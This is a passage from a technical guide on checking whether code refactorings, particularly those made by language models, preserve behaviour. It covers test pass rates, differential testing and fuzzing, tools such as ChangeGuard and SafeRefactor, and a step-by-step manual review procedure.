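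### How often models' refactorings pass

In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) gave a model 100 small Python classes from ClassEval, a benchmark that includes tests for each class. The prompt listed refactorings from Fowler's catalogue and asked the model to apply those that fitted. The model was GPT-4o-mini, though the paper calls it GPT-4o, which is a larger model. GPT-4o-mini is now very dated. They had the model refactor each class ten times.

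Across ten runs, an average of 84.4% of the refactored classes passed all their tests. Some 80% passed in every run, and 89% passed in at least one. If each class had an independent 84.4% chance of passing in each run, only about 18% would have passed all ten (0.844¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). The failures were therefore concentrated in particular classes, 11 of which never passed, and asking the model again rarely helped. Running the tests on the original classes would show whether any of those 11 had faulty tests.

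One failure involved a method for checking guests in to a hotel. If guests requested more rooms than they had booked, the original method returned `False` and left the booking unchanged. The model split the method into neatly named helpers, but its version checked only whether the number of rooms requested equalled the number booked. With two rooms booked and three requested, a case the tests happened to include, it subtracted three from two, stored −1 and returned `None`.

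ClassEval's tests cover 98.2% of the branches in the code, far more than the tests in many real projects. But the tests for `total` miss its error despite having full coverage, and Dristi and Dwyer found altered programs that passed benchmark tests. If the tests are correct, 84.4% is best read as an upper limit on the share of refactorings that preserved behaviour.

Xu and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o-mini on Java methods in full projects for SWE-Refactor, and only 48.9% of its refactorings compiled and passed the tests. The studies differ in programming language and in what they asked the model to do, but changing a method in a large project can also break code in many more ways. Xu and colleagues left out refactorings whose code no test runs, so the test suites had some chance of finding an error.

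The RefactoringMiner check lowered GPT-4o-mini's result to 39.9%. Tests can't replace such a check because, as *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) points out, an unchanged repository passes any behavioural test suite. In *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they asked agents to remove code smells. The best combination of agent and model passed the tests in 94% of cases but scored only about 50 out of 100 for removing the smell.

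Adding a second agent to review the code raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on SWE-Refactor to 52.7%. In the smaller sample, GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 138 of the 167 single refactorings but only 13 of the 33 that combined two operations, such as extracting a method and moving it. Most of its failures were refactorings that were incomplete or differed from the one requested, so its lower success rate on combinations doesn't show that it broke programs more often.

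| Study | Task | Model | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midolo and colleagues | Refactor a small Python class | GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Refactor a method in a Java project | GPT-4o-mini | 48.9% |
| Thillen and colleagues | Carry out a detailed refactoring across many files | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% |
| Thillen and colleagues | Same | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Speed up code or rewrite it in another language | Claude Opus 5 | 78.9% |
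| Wang and colleagues | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 79.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.0% |

An agent that runs the tests more often doesn't necessarily do better. Thillen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran them more often than GPT-5.2, but Claude also used search-and-replace commands indiscriminately, while GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits.

Wang and colleagues hid their tests, so the agents could not edit them or write code to suit them. The tests compared return values, exceptions, printed output and exit codes. Half of the tasks required a rewrite in another language, which goes beyond ordinary refactoring. On the other half, the six models passed 86.5% of the time, so the tests found changed behaviour in about one attempt in seven. However, the agents had to make the code faster, which calls for riskier edits than tidying it.

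## Comparing old and new code on generated inputs

The writer of a test has to think of an input and know the correct result. Someone who overlooks a tax rate of zero won't write the test that exposes the mistake in `total`. In a refactoring, though, the old code supplies the correct result for any input, so a script can choose and try thousands of inputs. Differential testing means running the old and new code on the same inputs and comparing what they do. Fuzzing means generating large numbers of inputs automatically.

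### One comparison, step by step

The reviewer first decides which inputs are permitted. For `total`, suppose a price is a whole number from 1 to 10,000 and a rate is either missing or a number from 0 to 1. Without these limits, a generator might try `total(100, "")` and report a difference that doesn't matter. Limits can also be too narrow. If rates start at 0.01, no generated input will expose the mistake.

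A short script can do most of the rest:

```python
import copy, random

def observe(f, args):
    args = copy.deepcopy(args)
    try:
        result = f(*args)
        return "returned", type(result), result, args
    except Exception as error:
        return "raised", type(error), str(error), args

for _ in range(2000):
    price = random.randint(1, 10_000)
    rate = random.choice([None, 0, random.random()])
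    if observe(old_total, (price, rate)) != observe(new_total, (price, rate)):
        print("Mismatch:", price, rate)
        break
```

Both versions must start from the same state, so each gets its own copy of the arguments. Suppose the old function sorts its caller's list in place and the new version doesn't. If they shared one list and the old version ran first, the new version would receive a sorted list, and the two results would match despite the change in behaviour.

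The script then compares whether the function returned or raised an exception, the result or error message, and the arguments afterwards. It checks the type of the result separately because `1`, `1.0` and `True` are equal in Python. It can still miss changes like one that Oliveira and colleagues describe, caused by a bug in the refactoring tool Rope. The original code uses a list that converts each piece of text into a `Word`, a special kind of text, but after the refactoring the list stores plain text. The two are equal in Python, and the script checks only the type of the whole result, not of the items inside, so it would miss the change.

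Functions can also print text, write files or call other functions. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2024) presents a tool for Python that compares arguments and return values, printed output, calls to outside functions, and exceptions.

The last step is to shrink the input that caused the mismatch, which the Python library Hypothesis does automatically. If the script reports `total(7312, 0)`, a shrinking tool tries simpler inputs and keeps each one that still produces a mismatch, until it reaches `total(1, 0)`, which gives 1 in the old code and 1.2 in the new. But if a price of zero were permitted, the tool might continue to `total(0, 0)`, where the two versions return `0` and `0.0`. A reviewer could dismiss that difference as harmless, so it helps to look at the original mismatch as well.

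The same method can shrink whole programs. Oliveira and colleagues repeatedly deleted code, reapplied the refactoring and kept only what they needed to reproduce the change in behaviour. The `Word` bug was found in a library of over 3,000 lines, and this process reduced it to an example of about 15 lines.

### False mismatches

Two equivalent versions can produce different results if something other than the code differs between the runs.

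| Source of trouble | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Database or files | The old code adds a customer, and the new code fails because the customer already exists | Restore the same data before each run |
| Clock | The versions run at different moments and record different times | Give both the same fixed time |
| Random numbers | Each version draws different numbers | Start both from the same random seed |
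| Outside services | Both versions charge the same credit card | Use a stand-in that only records the calls |
| Changed signature | The new code expects `tax_rate`, so a call with `rate=0` fails | Write an adapter that translates the call |
| Floating-point arithmetic | One version returns 110.0 and the other 110.00000000000001 | Allow a small tolerance |

It helps to compare the old code with itself first, because any mismatch must come from the setup or the old code's own randomness. This doesn't catch every harmless mismatch. Two versions may shuffle a list equally well but draw their random numbers in a different order, so they give different results even with the same seed. The reviewer then has to compare the distribution of many results from each version instead of individual results.

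Recording calls to outside services can also cause false alarms. Gröninger and colleagues tested ChangeGuard on 224 code changes they had labelled by hand. The tool wrongly reported a change in behaviour for 27 of them, and in 21 of those cases the edit had moved, removed or altered a function call. For example, if new code looks up a setting once instead of twice, the recorded calls differ even though the difference may not affect any caller.

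An adapter for a changed signature hides a difference that could matter to callers, so the reviewer should note the new signature separately. If a refactoring splits a function into several parts, there may be no single new function to compare with the old one. The simplest solution is to take an unchanged function that calls the refactored code and compare its results before and after the change.

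Choosing a tolerance takes some care. If a model rewrites `price * (1 + rate)` as `price + price * rate`, the result for a price of 100 and a rate of 0.1 changes from 110.00000000000001 to 110.0. A tolerance of a billionth of the result would ignore this difference, but a tolerance of one unit of currency would also ignore the 20% overcharge on anything that costs less than five. Even a tiny difference can have a large effect later. If a shop gives free delivery when the total is greater than 110, this customer gets it only with the old code. The reviewer should therefore also compare the code that uses the result.

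### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a generator picks the rate at random, with equal probability, from the 101 values 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00. Only a rate of zero exposes the mistake in `total`, so the chance that n draws all miss it is (100/101)ⁿ, which is 91% for ten draws and 5% for 300.

A generator that draws any decimal number between 0 and 1 is far less likely to produce exactly zero. Python's `random.random()` chooses among 2⁵³ equally spaced numbers, so the chance of zero is about one in nine quadrillion, and millions of draws would almost certainly miss it.

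ChangeGuard has a better way of choosing values. It runs a function without the rest of the project, and a small neural network predicts what type each missing value should have. For a decimal number, the tool picks from −100, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10, 100 and any decimals in the code. The only decimal in the code of `total` is 0.2, so each decimal the tool picks for the rate has a one in eight chance of being zero.

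| How the generator draws the rate | Chance of zero per draw | Ten draws all miss | 300 draws all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.01 from 0 to 1 | 1 in 101 | 91% | 5% |
| Any decimal from 0 to 1 | 1 in 2⁵³ | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| ChangeGuard's list of decimals | 1 in 8 | 26% | Almost 0% |

Human programmers make the same mistake with zero. Gröninger and colleagues found it in Scrapy, a Python tool for collecting data from websites. A developer tried to simplify the line that sets how many times Scrapy retries a failed request by using `or` to fall back on the default. A request with a limit of zero retries then got the default number instead. ChangeGuard detects this error, which the developers noticed and fixed several days later.

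Running ChangeGuard for longer helps much less than choosing good input values. It tests each change with up to 300 runs. A single run was enough to find a difference for 76 of 299 changes, and the last hundred runs found a difference for only one more change.

Some mistakes appear only when several conditions hold at once. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the Java editor IntelliJ IDEA. The original code reads the first item of an array only if a flag is true. The editor moves this code into a new method and passes the first item as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before calling a method, so the new code crashes if the array is empty, even when the flag is false. If a generator chose the flag and an array length from 0 to 9 at random, only one input in 20 would expose the bug (1/2 × 1/10).

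Coverage-guided fuzzers search for such cases more systematically. They record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep inputs that reach something new, and alter those to make more. This works well when a difference lies behind an unusual condition, but it helps little with `total`. A rate of zero follows the same path as 0.1 in the old code and the same path as a missing rate in the new code. Once the fuzzer has tried 0.1 and a missing rate, it has covered every path in both versions without finding the mistake.

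### What 2,000 matches establish

If a share p of inputs would produce a mismatch, the chance that n independent inputs all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could reasonably be after 2,000 matches, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

If the old and new code agree on 2,000 independently generated inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.15% of inputs produce a mismatch. For n inputs, this limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 0.3% for 1,000 inputs. The calculation doesn't strictly apply to coverage-guided fuzzers, because they make new inputs from earlier ones, so the inputs aren't independent.

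More importantly, the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way. For example, a reviewer tests `total` with 2,000 random decimals between 0 and 1 for a shop where 5% of sales are tax-exempt, and all the results match. The bound of 0.15% is correct for random decimals, but the shop will overcharge on the 5% of sales that are exempt. Adding inputs from the shop's sales records would expose the mistake almost immediately.

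### How often models' refactorings differ

Dristi and Dwyer compared old and new code in this way for refactorings by six models. They took 364 Python problems from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of single functions, and APPS, which has whole programs. They asked each model to rewrite every original solution twice, once to make it faster and once to simplify it. This produced 4,368 refactorings, and they analysed the 3,538 that compiled and did not time out.

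The inputs came from a method in their earlier paper, *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025). GPT-4 worked out what inputs each program accepts, including how its arguments depend on each other, and people checked the answers. The fuzzer Atheris then generated the 1,000 or 2,000 inputs for each program.

| Model | Non-equivalent refactorings |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.1% |
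| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

Overall, about 26% of the generated code was not equivalent to the original, whether the models were asked for speed or for simplicity, but individual models differed a lot between the two tasks. GPT-4o was more reliable when simplifying than when optimising on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, it changed behaviour in 8.5% of simplifications and 19.7% of optimisations. CodeLlama and Olmo-3 were less reliable when simplifying, perhaps because they more often returned the code unchanged when asked for speed. The prompts allowed this if a model could not improve the code safely.

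The researchers also ran each benchmark's own tests on the 933 non-equivalent programs. The tests missed 202 of them, or 21.65%. This percentage is a share of the non-equivalent programs, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the refactorings that pass the tests are wrong.

A reviewer needs to know how often a refactoring that passes the tests is still wrong. Fuzzing found no difference in 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 programs. If all of these pass the tests, then adding the 202 non-equivalent programs that also pass gives 2,605 + 202 = 2,807. Discarding the programs that fail would therefore reduce the share of non-equivalent programs in this collection from 26.4% to 7.2%.

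| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Programs analysed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed the tests | Share of passing programs that are non-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.72%) | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.65%) | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.41%) | 9.6% |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (21.65%) | 7.2% |

The tests missed a similar share of the wrong programs on every benchmark, but APPS had more wrong programs, so a passing program there is more likely to be wrong. APPS also has the most tests per problem, though Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of them check the same paths.

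The true figure could be higher than 7.2%, because the fuzzer may have missed some differences, and because any equivalent program that failed a test would reduce the number that passed. It could be lower if some mismatches came from inputs the programs were never meant to accept. The 7.2% figure also doesn't measure how serious the differences are, because a program that differs on one input in 2,000 counts the same as one that differs on all of them.

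Gröninger and colleagues applied ChangeGuard to functions from real Python projects, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had refactored. The tool reported changed behaviour in 87 of 187 refactorings by GPT-3.5 (47%) and 143 of 258 by GPT-4 (55%). Both shares are too high because some reports were false alarms. The researchers checked 30 reports for each model and confirmed 21 for GPT-3.5 and 16 for GPT-4. Scaling the counts accordingly gives about 33% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for GPT-4. These are rough estimates from small samples, and they leave out any changes that the tool missed.

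One of GPT-4's mistakes was in a function that decides whether to collect a statistic, given a list of names to include and a list to exclude. If there was only an exclusion list, the old code accepted everything that wasn't on it, but GPT-4's shorter version rejected everything.

All of these models are now old. *RefactorAssist* isn't much more current, since its best models were GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet. It reports that even its strongest model failed unit tests 19.2% of the time. The newest results are still those from *FrontierRefactor*, which reports about one failure in seven attempts. That figure comes from ordinary tests, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% to 35% from fuzzing.

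### SafeRefactor

Researchers used generated tests to check refactorings long before language models wrote any. Soares, Gheyi and Serey, in *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, describe SafeRefactor, a tool for Java that works as follows:

1. Find the methods that exist in both versions of the program.
2. Generate tests for those methods.
3. Run the tests on the old program.
4. Run the same tests on the new program.
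5. Report a change in behaviour if any test passes on one version and fails on the other.

The tests come from Randoop, which builds random sequences of method calls and records the results. By default, it has two seconds to do this. Soares, Gheyi and Massoni give an example in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*. A class has a method `k` that returns 1, and its subclass has its own `k` that returns 2. Another method in the subclass calls the parent's `k`. When the Eclipse editor moved this method into the parent class, it changed the call, which then reached the subclass's `k` and returned 2. In two seconds, Randoop generated 78 tests, of which 64 passed before the move and failed after it.

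SafeRefactor also checked refactorings of seven real programs with 3,000 to 100,000 lines of code. The developers had run their own tests and believed that behaviour was unchanged. The tool found one change in behaviour, in the drawing program JHotDraw, and two compilation errors. In a catalogue of refactorings known to be faulty, it detected all but one of the behaviour changes.

Soares and colleagues tested three refactoring tools by generating thousands of tiny Java programs for them to edit. SafeRefactor checked 153,444 of these edits and helped identify 63 bugs that changed behaviour and 57 that caused compilation errors.

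SafeRefactor has trouble with renamed code because it can only test methods with the same signature in both versions. When Eclipse renamed classes, the generated tests ran an average of 54% of the statements in the new programs, although most of them had fewer than 15 lines. Wang, Xu and Tan (2025), in *Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM*, similarly criticise tools of this kind for neglecting methods that a refactoring adds or deletes. SafeRefactor never tests a new method if nothing else calls it.

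Many of the tests SafeRefactor generates are irrelevant. *Making refactoring safer through impact analysis* (Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which only 66% of the tests run any code that the refactoring affects. The paper's improved version, SafeRefactorImpact, first works out which methods the edit could affect, including methods that call the changed code indirectly, and generates tests only for those. In a comparison on 45 code changes, it found changes in behaviour that SafeRefactor missed.

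### What generated tests miss

Even good test generators miss many faulty refactorings. In a student thesis, Cordeiro (2021) deliberately introduced errors that can occur when a programmer moves part of a method into a new one. Tests generated by EvoSuite detected 55.8% of them, tests generated by Randoop detected 46.7%, and the projects' handwritten tests detected 61.9%.

Different test generators find different changes in behaviour. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) reports 89 changes that at least one generator detected. EvoSuite found 47 and Randoop 37, and every tool found at least one that all the others missed. The 89 exclude changes that every tool missed, so even EvoSuite probably found fewer than half of the total.

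Sometimes a generator fails to produce any tests. Ayub and colleagues tried Randoop in place of the language model that writes tests in their tool SemaDiff. Randoop generated tests for only 100 of 183 Java commits, and on those commits its tests reached about half as many changed lines as the language model's.

For most of these faults, one well-chosen input would be enough to reveal the problem. Gheyi and colleagues collected 41 changes in behaviour from bug reports about refactoring tools and wrote a single test for each. Every test passed on the old program and failed on the new one. The researchers already knew what was wrong, though, whereas a generator has to find the right input without this knowledge. The programs were also short, with at most 28 lines.

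### Letting a language model choose the inputs

*DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that shows a model what changed in a Python program and asks for tests that reach the changed code. The tool found differences in behaviour in 78.2% of pull requests, which suggests that a model can often find an input on which two versions differ. Most pull requests are supposed to change behaviour, so this figure isn't a failure rate.

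Models are less reliable at predicting the correct outputs. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to public Java and Python programs and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests for the changed code. When the change altered behaviour, about a fifth of the 119,163 tests failed on the changed code, and more than 99% of those passed on the original program. The researchers think that the models relied on programs from their training data instead of working out what the new code did.

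Running the old code on inputs the model suggests is a safer way to get the expected outputs than relying on the model's memory of the original. That memory could help catch a faulty refactoring, but harmless edits, such as renaming a variable, also reduced the pass rate to 79%, so many failures would be false alarms.

In *DIFUZZI*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) use a model to write a small program that turns a fuzzer's random bytes into suitable inputs for the old and new code. For a function that searches a sorted list, for instance, the program produces sorted lists and numbers to search for, some in the list and some not. The tool tries this generator on 100 random byte sequences and sends any errors back to the model to fix. The tool gives up if three attempts fail. Otherwise, a coverage-guided fuzzer runs both versions of the code until it has tried 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds have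 passed.

In a test on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, DIFUZZI detected every pair whose behaviour differed because of one small deliberate edit. Among pairs of independently written solutions to the same problem, it detected 92% of those that the benchmark's tests had shown to be different. Although fuzzing can find changes that tests miss, here it missed the other 8%, so a reviewer should still run the existing tests. These pairs were not refactorings, so the results don't measure how often newer models change behaviour.

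DIFUZZI does little to check whether a refactoring preserves exceptions. It treats an input as valid only if the old code finishes normally, and just 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made the old code fail. It would therefore probably miss a refactoring that replaces `prices[key]` with `prices.get(key)`, because the two differ only when the key is missing and the old code raises an error. If both versions fail, the tool counts that as agreement, even if they raise different exceptions. It also compares only return values or printed output, so refactored code could stop saving a file and still get a perfect score.

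## Reading the change for altered behaviour

Someone who reads both versions can consider inputs that a fuzzer would never try, and files, exceptions and timing that a comparison script ignores. But readers get tired, skip lines and trust familiar idioms, so it helps to follow a fixed procedure:

1. Write down which behaviours count and which inputs are permitted.
2. Separate the requested refactoring from any other edits.
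3. Check the preconditions of each refactoring.
4. Follow awkward values through the old code and then the new code.
5. For every suspected difference, write down an input that would expose it, and run both versions on it.

### Decide what counts

For `total`, the behaviours that matter might be the returned price, the function's name and its parameters. The permitted rates can be the same as for generated inputs, where the rate is either missing or a number from 0 to 1.

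Larger changes need finer distinctions, and a reviewer could adapt the written scale in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). Two versions are fully equivalent on this scale if they differ only in details such as formatting, comments and local variable names. One step down, error messages may be worded differently as long as the exception type is the same. Versions that do different work for the same result, such as checking the parts of a condition in a different order, rank lower still.

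A reviewer may need to adjust what counts as observable behaviour. For example, the wording of an error message counts if another program searches the message for the word "timeout".

### Separate the extra edits

Reviewers usually read a diff, which lists the lines that a change removes and adds. If a function moves to another file, an ordinary diff shows all of it as deleted in one place and added in the other, so reviewers can easily miss a line that changed on the way. The command `git diff --color-moved` uses a separate colour for lines that moved unchanged, which makes the altered ones stand out.

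Coding agents often mix refactoring with other work. Horikawa and colleagues found that 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. They advise developers to tell agents not to refactor beyond the task and to put clean-up in separate commits.

People also mix other edits into their refactorings. Moreira (2019) studied these edits and found 14.4% of them inside the refactored code itself. They most often altered method calls, `if` statements, variable declarations, assignments and `return` statements, all of which can easily affect behaviour.

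A reviewer can mark each changed line in the diff as part of the requested refactoring, necessary to make it work (such as a new import), or extra. Looking for missing edits is just as important. Alves (2015) automated these checks for common Java refactorings with RefDistiller, a tool that flags missing and extra edits. It detected 97% of the faults in a set of deliberately faulty refactorings. A language model's mistakes may be more varied than those in that set, but the result suggests that departures from a refactoring's standard form are a good place to look for bugs.

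This step needs a specific request, because if the programmer only asked the model to "tidy up" `total`, no edit is clearly extra. The reviewer then has to name what the model did. Here, it used `or` instead of an `if` to fill in a default value.

### Check the preconditions

Once a refactoring has a name, the reviewer can ask what must be true for it to be safe.

| Refactoring | What must be true | What can go wrong |
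|---|---|---|
| Rename | Nothing nearby already uses the new name, and every use of the old name has changed | A variable becomes `max`, and a later call to Python's own `max()` fails |
| Extract a variable | Evaluating the expression earlier is harmless | `if items and items[0] > 5` gets the line `first = items[0]` above it, which fails on an empty list |
| Inline a variable | Nothing changes the value between the old definition and the place of use | The old code stored `len(queue)` before removing an item; the new code calls `len(queue)` afterwards and gets one less |
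| Extract a function | The new function gets every value it needs, and an early exit still ends the right function | A `return` in the extracted lines now leaves only the new function, and the rest of the old one runs |
| Inline a function | Each argument is still evaluated once | `square(next_id())` becomes `next_id() * next_id()`, which uses up two IDs |
| Replace a condition | Both conditions agree on every permitted input | `rate is None` becomes `not rate`, which is also true for zero |

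Refactoring tools also make such mistakes. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) reports tests of Python tools on awkward tasks. Renaming a field to a Python keyword, such as `class`, went wrong in 166 of 167 attempts. The tools sometimes safely refused to inline functions with several `return` statements, whereas a language model will usually return some code.

The diff often doesn't contain enough information to check a precondition. Whether calling `next_id()` twice is harmless depends on what that function does, and it may be defined in a file the change doesn't touch. Gheyi and colleagues say that human reviewers can also struggle to judge a refactoring from the diff alone when its effect depends on code elsewhere.

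### Follow awkward values

The reviewer now picks inputs and works out by hand what each version does with them. For `total`, three kinds of rate are enough:

| Rate supplied | Rate the old code uses | Rate the new code uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every other permitted rate behaves like 0.1, so the table covers them all.

In other code, good values to try include an empty list, an empty string, a list with one item, and any limit along with the numbers on either side of it. If the code compares a quantity with 10, for instance, those numbers are 9, 10 and 11.

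It also helps to check what happens when each outside call fails. Suppose the old code charges a customer's card and then saves the order, and a model swaps the two lines. The results are the same if both steps succeed. But if the bank declines the card, the new code leaves an unpaid order in the database, whereas the old code saves nothing.

When a difference seems likely, the reviewer should write down an input and the result expected from each version of the code. For `total`, the input is `total(100, 0)` and the expected results are 100 and 120. Running both versions on that input takes a few seconds and shows whether the reviewer has read the code correctly. The example also gives the model or its user something definite to fix, and the input can become a permanent test.

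Sometimes the reviewer suspects a difference in behaviour but can't find an input that exposes it. Code elsewhere may rule out every such input, or one may exist but be hard to find. The question then remains open, and the reviewer can reject the edit if it brings little benefit.

### What three readers found after the tests

*An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used both tests and human readers to check refactorings by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A journal published the study in 2025 as *Exploring the potential of general purpose LLMs in automated software refactoring*. Both models are long out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the study gives a good idea of what readers can find that tests miss.

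The researchers collected 180 refactorings, 20 of each of nine types, that developers had made in 20 Java projects. They used only recent changes so that the models would not have seen them in training. The developers had often changed other things at the same time, so the researchers took the finished code and undid only the refactoring by hand. They then gave each model the file and told it which part to refactor and how. GPT-4 proposed 176 solutions and Gemini 137, for a total of 313.

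The researchers used 102 unit tests, 59 from the projects and 43 from a test generator. All of the tests passed on the original code, and only four of the models' solutions failed testing. Three developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, then read the solutions that had passed and those for which no tests could be generated. They rated the solutions independently, with high agreement (kappa of 0.82). If any of them thought a solution was buggy, all three discussed it until they agreed.

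In the end they judged 22 solutions to be buggy. Eighteen changed behaviour and four had what the paper calls syntax errors, meaning that the code didn't compile. Adding up the results by type shows that renaming was the safest:

| Refactoring | Proposed solutions | Judged buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a class, method or variable | 99 | 10 (10.1%) |
| Inline a method or variable | 70 | 7 (10.0%) |
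| Rename an attribute, method, parameter or variable | 144 | 5 (3.5%) |
| Total | 313 | 22 (7.0%) |

Four solutions failed the tests and four didn't compile, but the paper doesn't report whether these were the same four. Although code that doesn't compile can't pass a test, some of the solutions that didn't compile may not have had any tests. If they were the same four, the tests found none of the 18 changes in behaviour. If the two groups didn't overlap, and every failure was a real change in behaviour, the tests found four. The readers therefore found at least 14 of the 18 without help from a failed test.

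This doesn't show that reading is better than testing in general. There were only 102 tests for 180 refactorings, and some solutions had none. A larger suite or a good fuzzer might have caught many of the same bugs.

The paper's figures for the two models don't add up. It attributes 10 changes in behaviour to GPT-4 and 6 to Gemini, which makes 16, but it reports a total of 18. GPT-4's 10 changes and three compilation errors match the 13 buggy solutions reported for it. Gemini's 6 changes and one compilation error make 7, but the paper reports 9. All the totals would fit if Gemini had changed behaviour in 8 cases, so the 6 is probably a mistake.

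GPT-4's error rate of 7.4% is also low compared with the rough estimate of 30% from ChangeGuard's results on Python code. The gap may be due to differences in the tasks, since Liu and colleagues named a specific refactoring in every request and four of their nine types were renamings. The readers may also have missed some changes in behaviour. The two studies don't provide enough information to tell how much each explanation contributes.

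Apart from their bugs, the buggy solutions were often well written. Liu and colleagues repaired the 22 by hand and had the developers rate them again, and the developers considered 16 at least as good as the original programmer's refactoring. A reviewer who reads mainly for style would probably have liked most of the buggy versions.

### A lost null check and a misplaced variable

One of GPT-4's mistakes was in JGit, a Java version of the version-control system Git. The code creates a branch, a separate line of development, from a starting point that the user may specify. GPT-4 had to inline a variable elsewhere in the method, and it did so correctly. But it also rewrote this part, shown here in simplified form:

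```java
String fullName = null;
if (startPoint != null) {
    Ref base = repo.findRef(startPoint);
    if (base != null)
        fullName = base.getName();
}
```

GPT-4 replaced it with a single expression:

```java
String fullName = startPoint != null
    ? repo.findRef(startPoint).getName()
    : null;
```

The old code checks for `null`, Java's missing value, in two places. It first checks whether the user gave a starting point and then whether `findRef` found a reference, such as a branch, with that name. The new code keeps only the first check. Three starting points show the effect:

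| Starting point | Old code | GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | `fullName` is `null` | `fullName` is `null` |
| The name of an existing branch | `fullName` is the branch's full name | Same |
| The ID of a commit | `fullName` is `null` | The program throws an exception |

Starting a branch from a commit's ID is normal in Git. The ID isn't the name of a reference, so `findRef` returns `null`, and calling `getName()` on `null` causes the exception. A test that only starts branches from other branches would pass.

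A reviewer who checked only the requested refactoring would approve this change. Marking the extra edits makes the problem much easier to find, because it shows that the second `if` has disappeared even though inlining the other variable didn't require changing it.

GPT-4's mistake in Checkstyle, a tool that checks the style of Java code, was of a different kind. The task was to store a file's path in a variable, and GPT-4 created the variable inside a `try` block:

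```java
try {
    final String path = file.getPath();
    // process the file
}
catch (Exception ex) {
    throw new CheckstyleException("..." + path, ex);
}
```

In Java, a variable declared inside a `try` block can't be used in the `catch` block that handles its errors. The code parses but doesn't compile, because `path` is undefined in the `catch` block. The original developer had declared `path` before the `try`, where both blocks can use it.

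That fix, too, preserves behaviour only if the line moved out of the `try` block can't throw an exception that the `catch` block would have handled. Here it can't, because `getPath()` just returns text that the program already has. If the line read from a disk, moving it could change which exception the caller gets.

The same mistake is harder to notice in Python. A variable assigned in a `try` block is available in the `except` block, but only if the assignment ran before the error. If an earlier line fails, the `except` block itself fails when it uses the variable, and the caller gets the wrong exception. The reviewer therefore has to trace what happens when each line in the `try` block fails.

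### How many bugs reviewers miss

Liu and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so their study can't show how many changes the readers missed, but experiments with planted bugs can. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 people reviewed five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, without knowing that two of the files contained a bug.

One bug was similar to the mistake in `total`. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code tests for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other was a missing `break` statement, which added an extra charge for shipping to the UK.

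Of the 106 reviewers, 52 found the discount bug, 50 found the shipping bug and 30 found neither. Only 26 found both. The order of the files also mattered:

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance. For the discount, the researchers report 64% lower odds of finding the bug in the last file. Odds compare the people who found the bug with those who didn't, so the share who found it fell by less, about two fifths, from 61% to 36%.

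These reviewers were probably more careful than average, since the researchers excluded anyone who left no comments and finished in under ten minutes. But they were reviewing new code. In a refactoring, the reviewer can compare each condition with the old one, which should make a changed limit easier to spot.

If each of the three readers in Liu and colleagues' study had a 50% chance of noticing each change, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss one change in eight. Some changes are hard for everyone to see, so the real share could be higher. The 18 changes they found are best treated as a minimum.

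Reviewers also tend to look for things other than altered behaviour. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects people find in code review don't concern what the code does. Many comments are about names or structure, and a refactoring gives reviewers more reason to make them because its purpose is to improve the structure.

A checklist doesn't necessarily help reviewers find more defects. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found about 35% of defects and those without one found about 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same paper cites an experiment on requirements documents in which checklists also didn't help, but reviewers who worked through specific scenarios found more faults. These results give some reason to prefer tracing a specific call such as `total(100,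 0)` to ticking a box marked "boundary cases checked", though neither experiment involved refactorings.

### Large changes and tired reviewers

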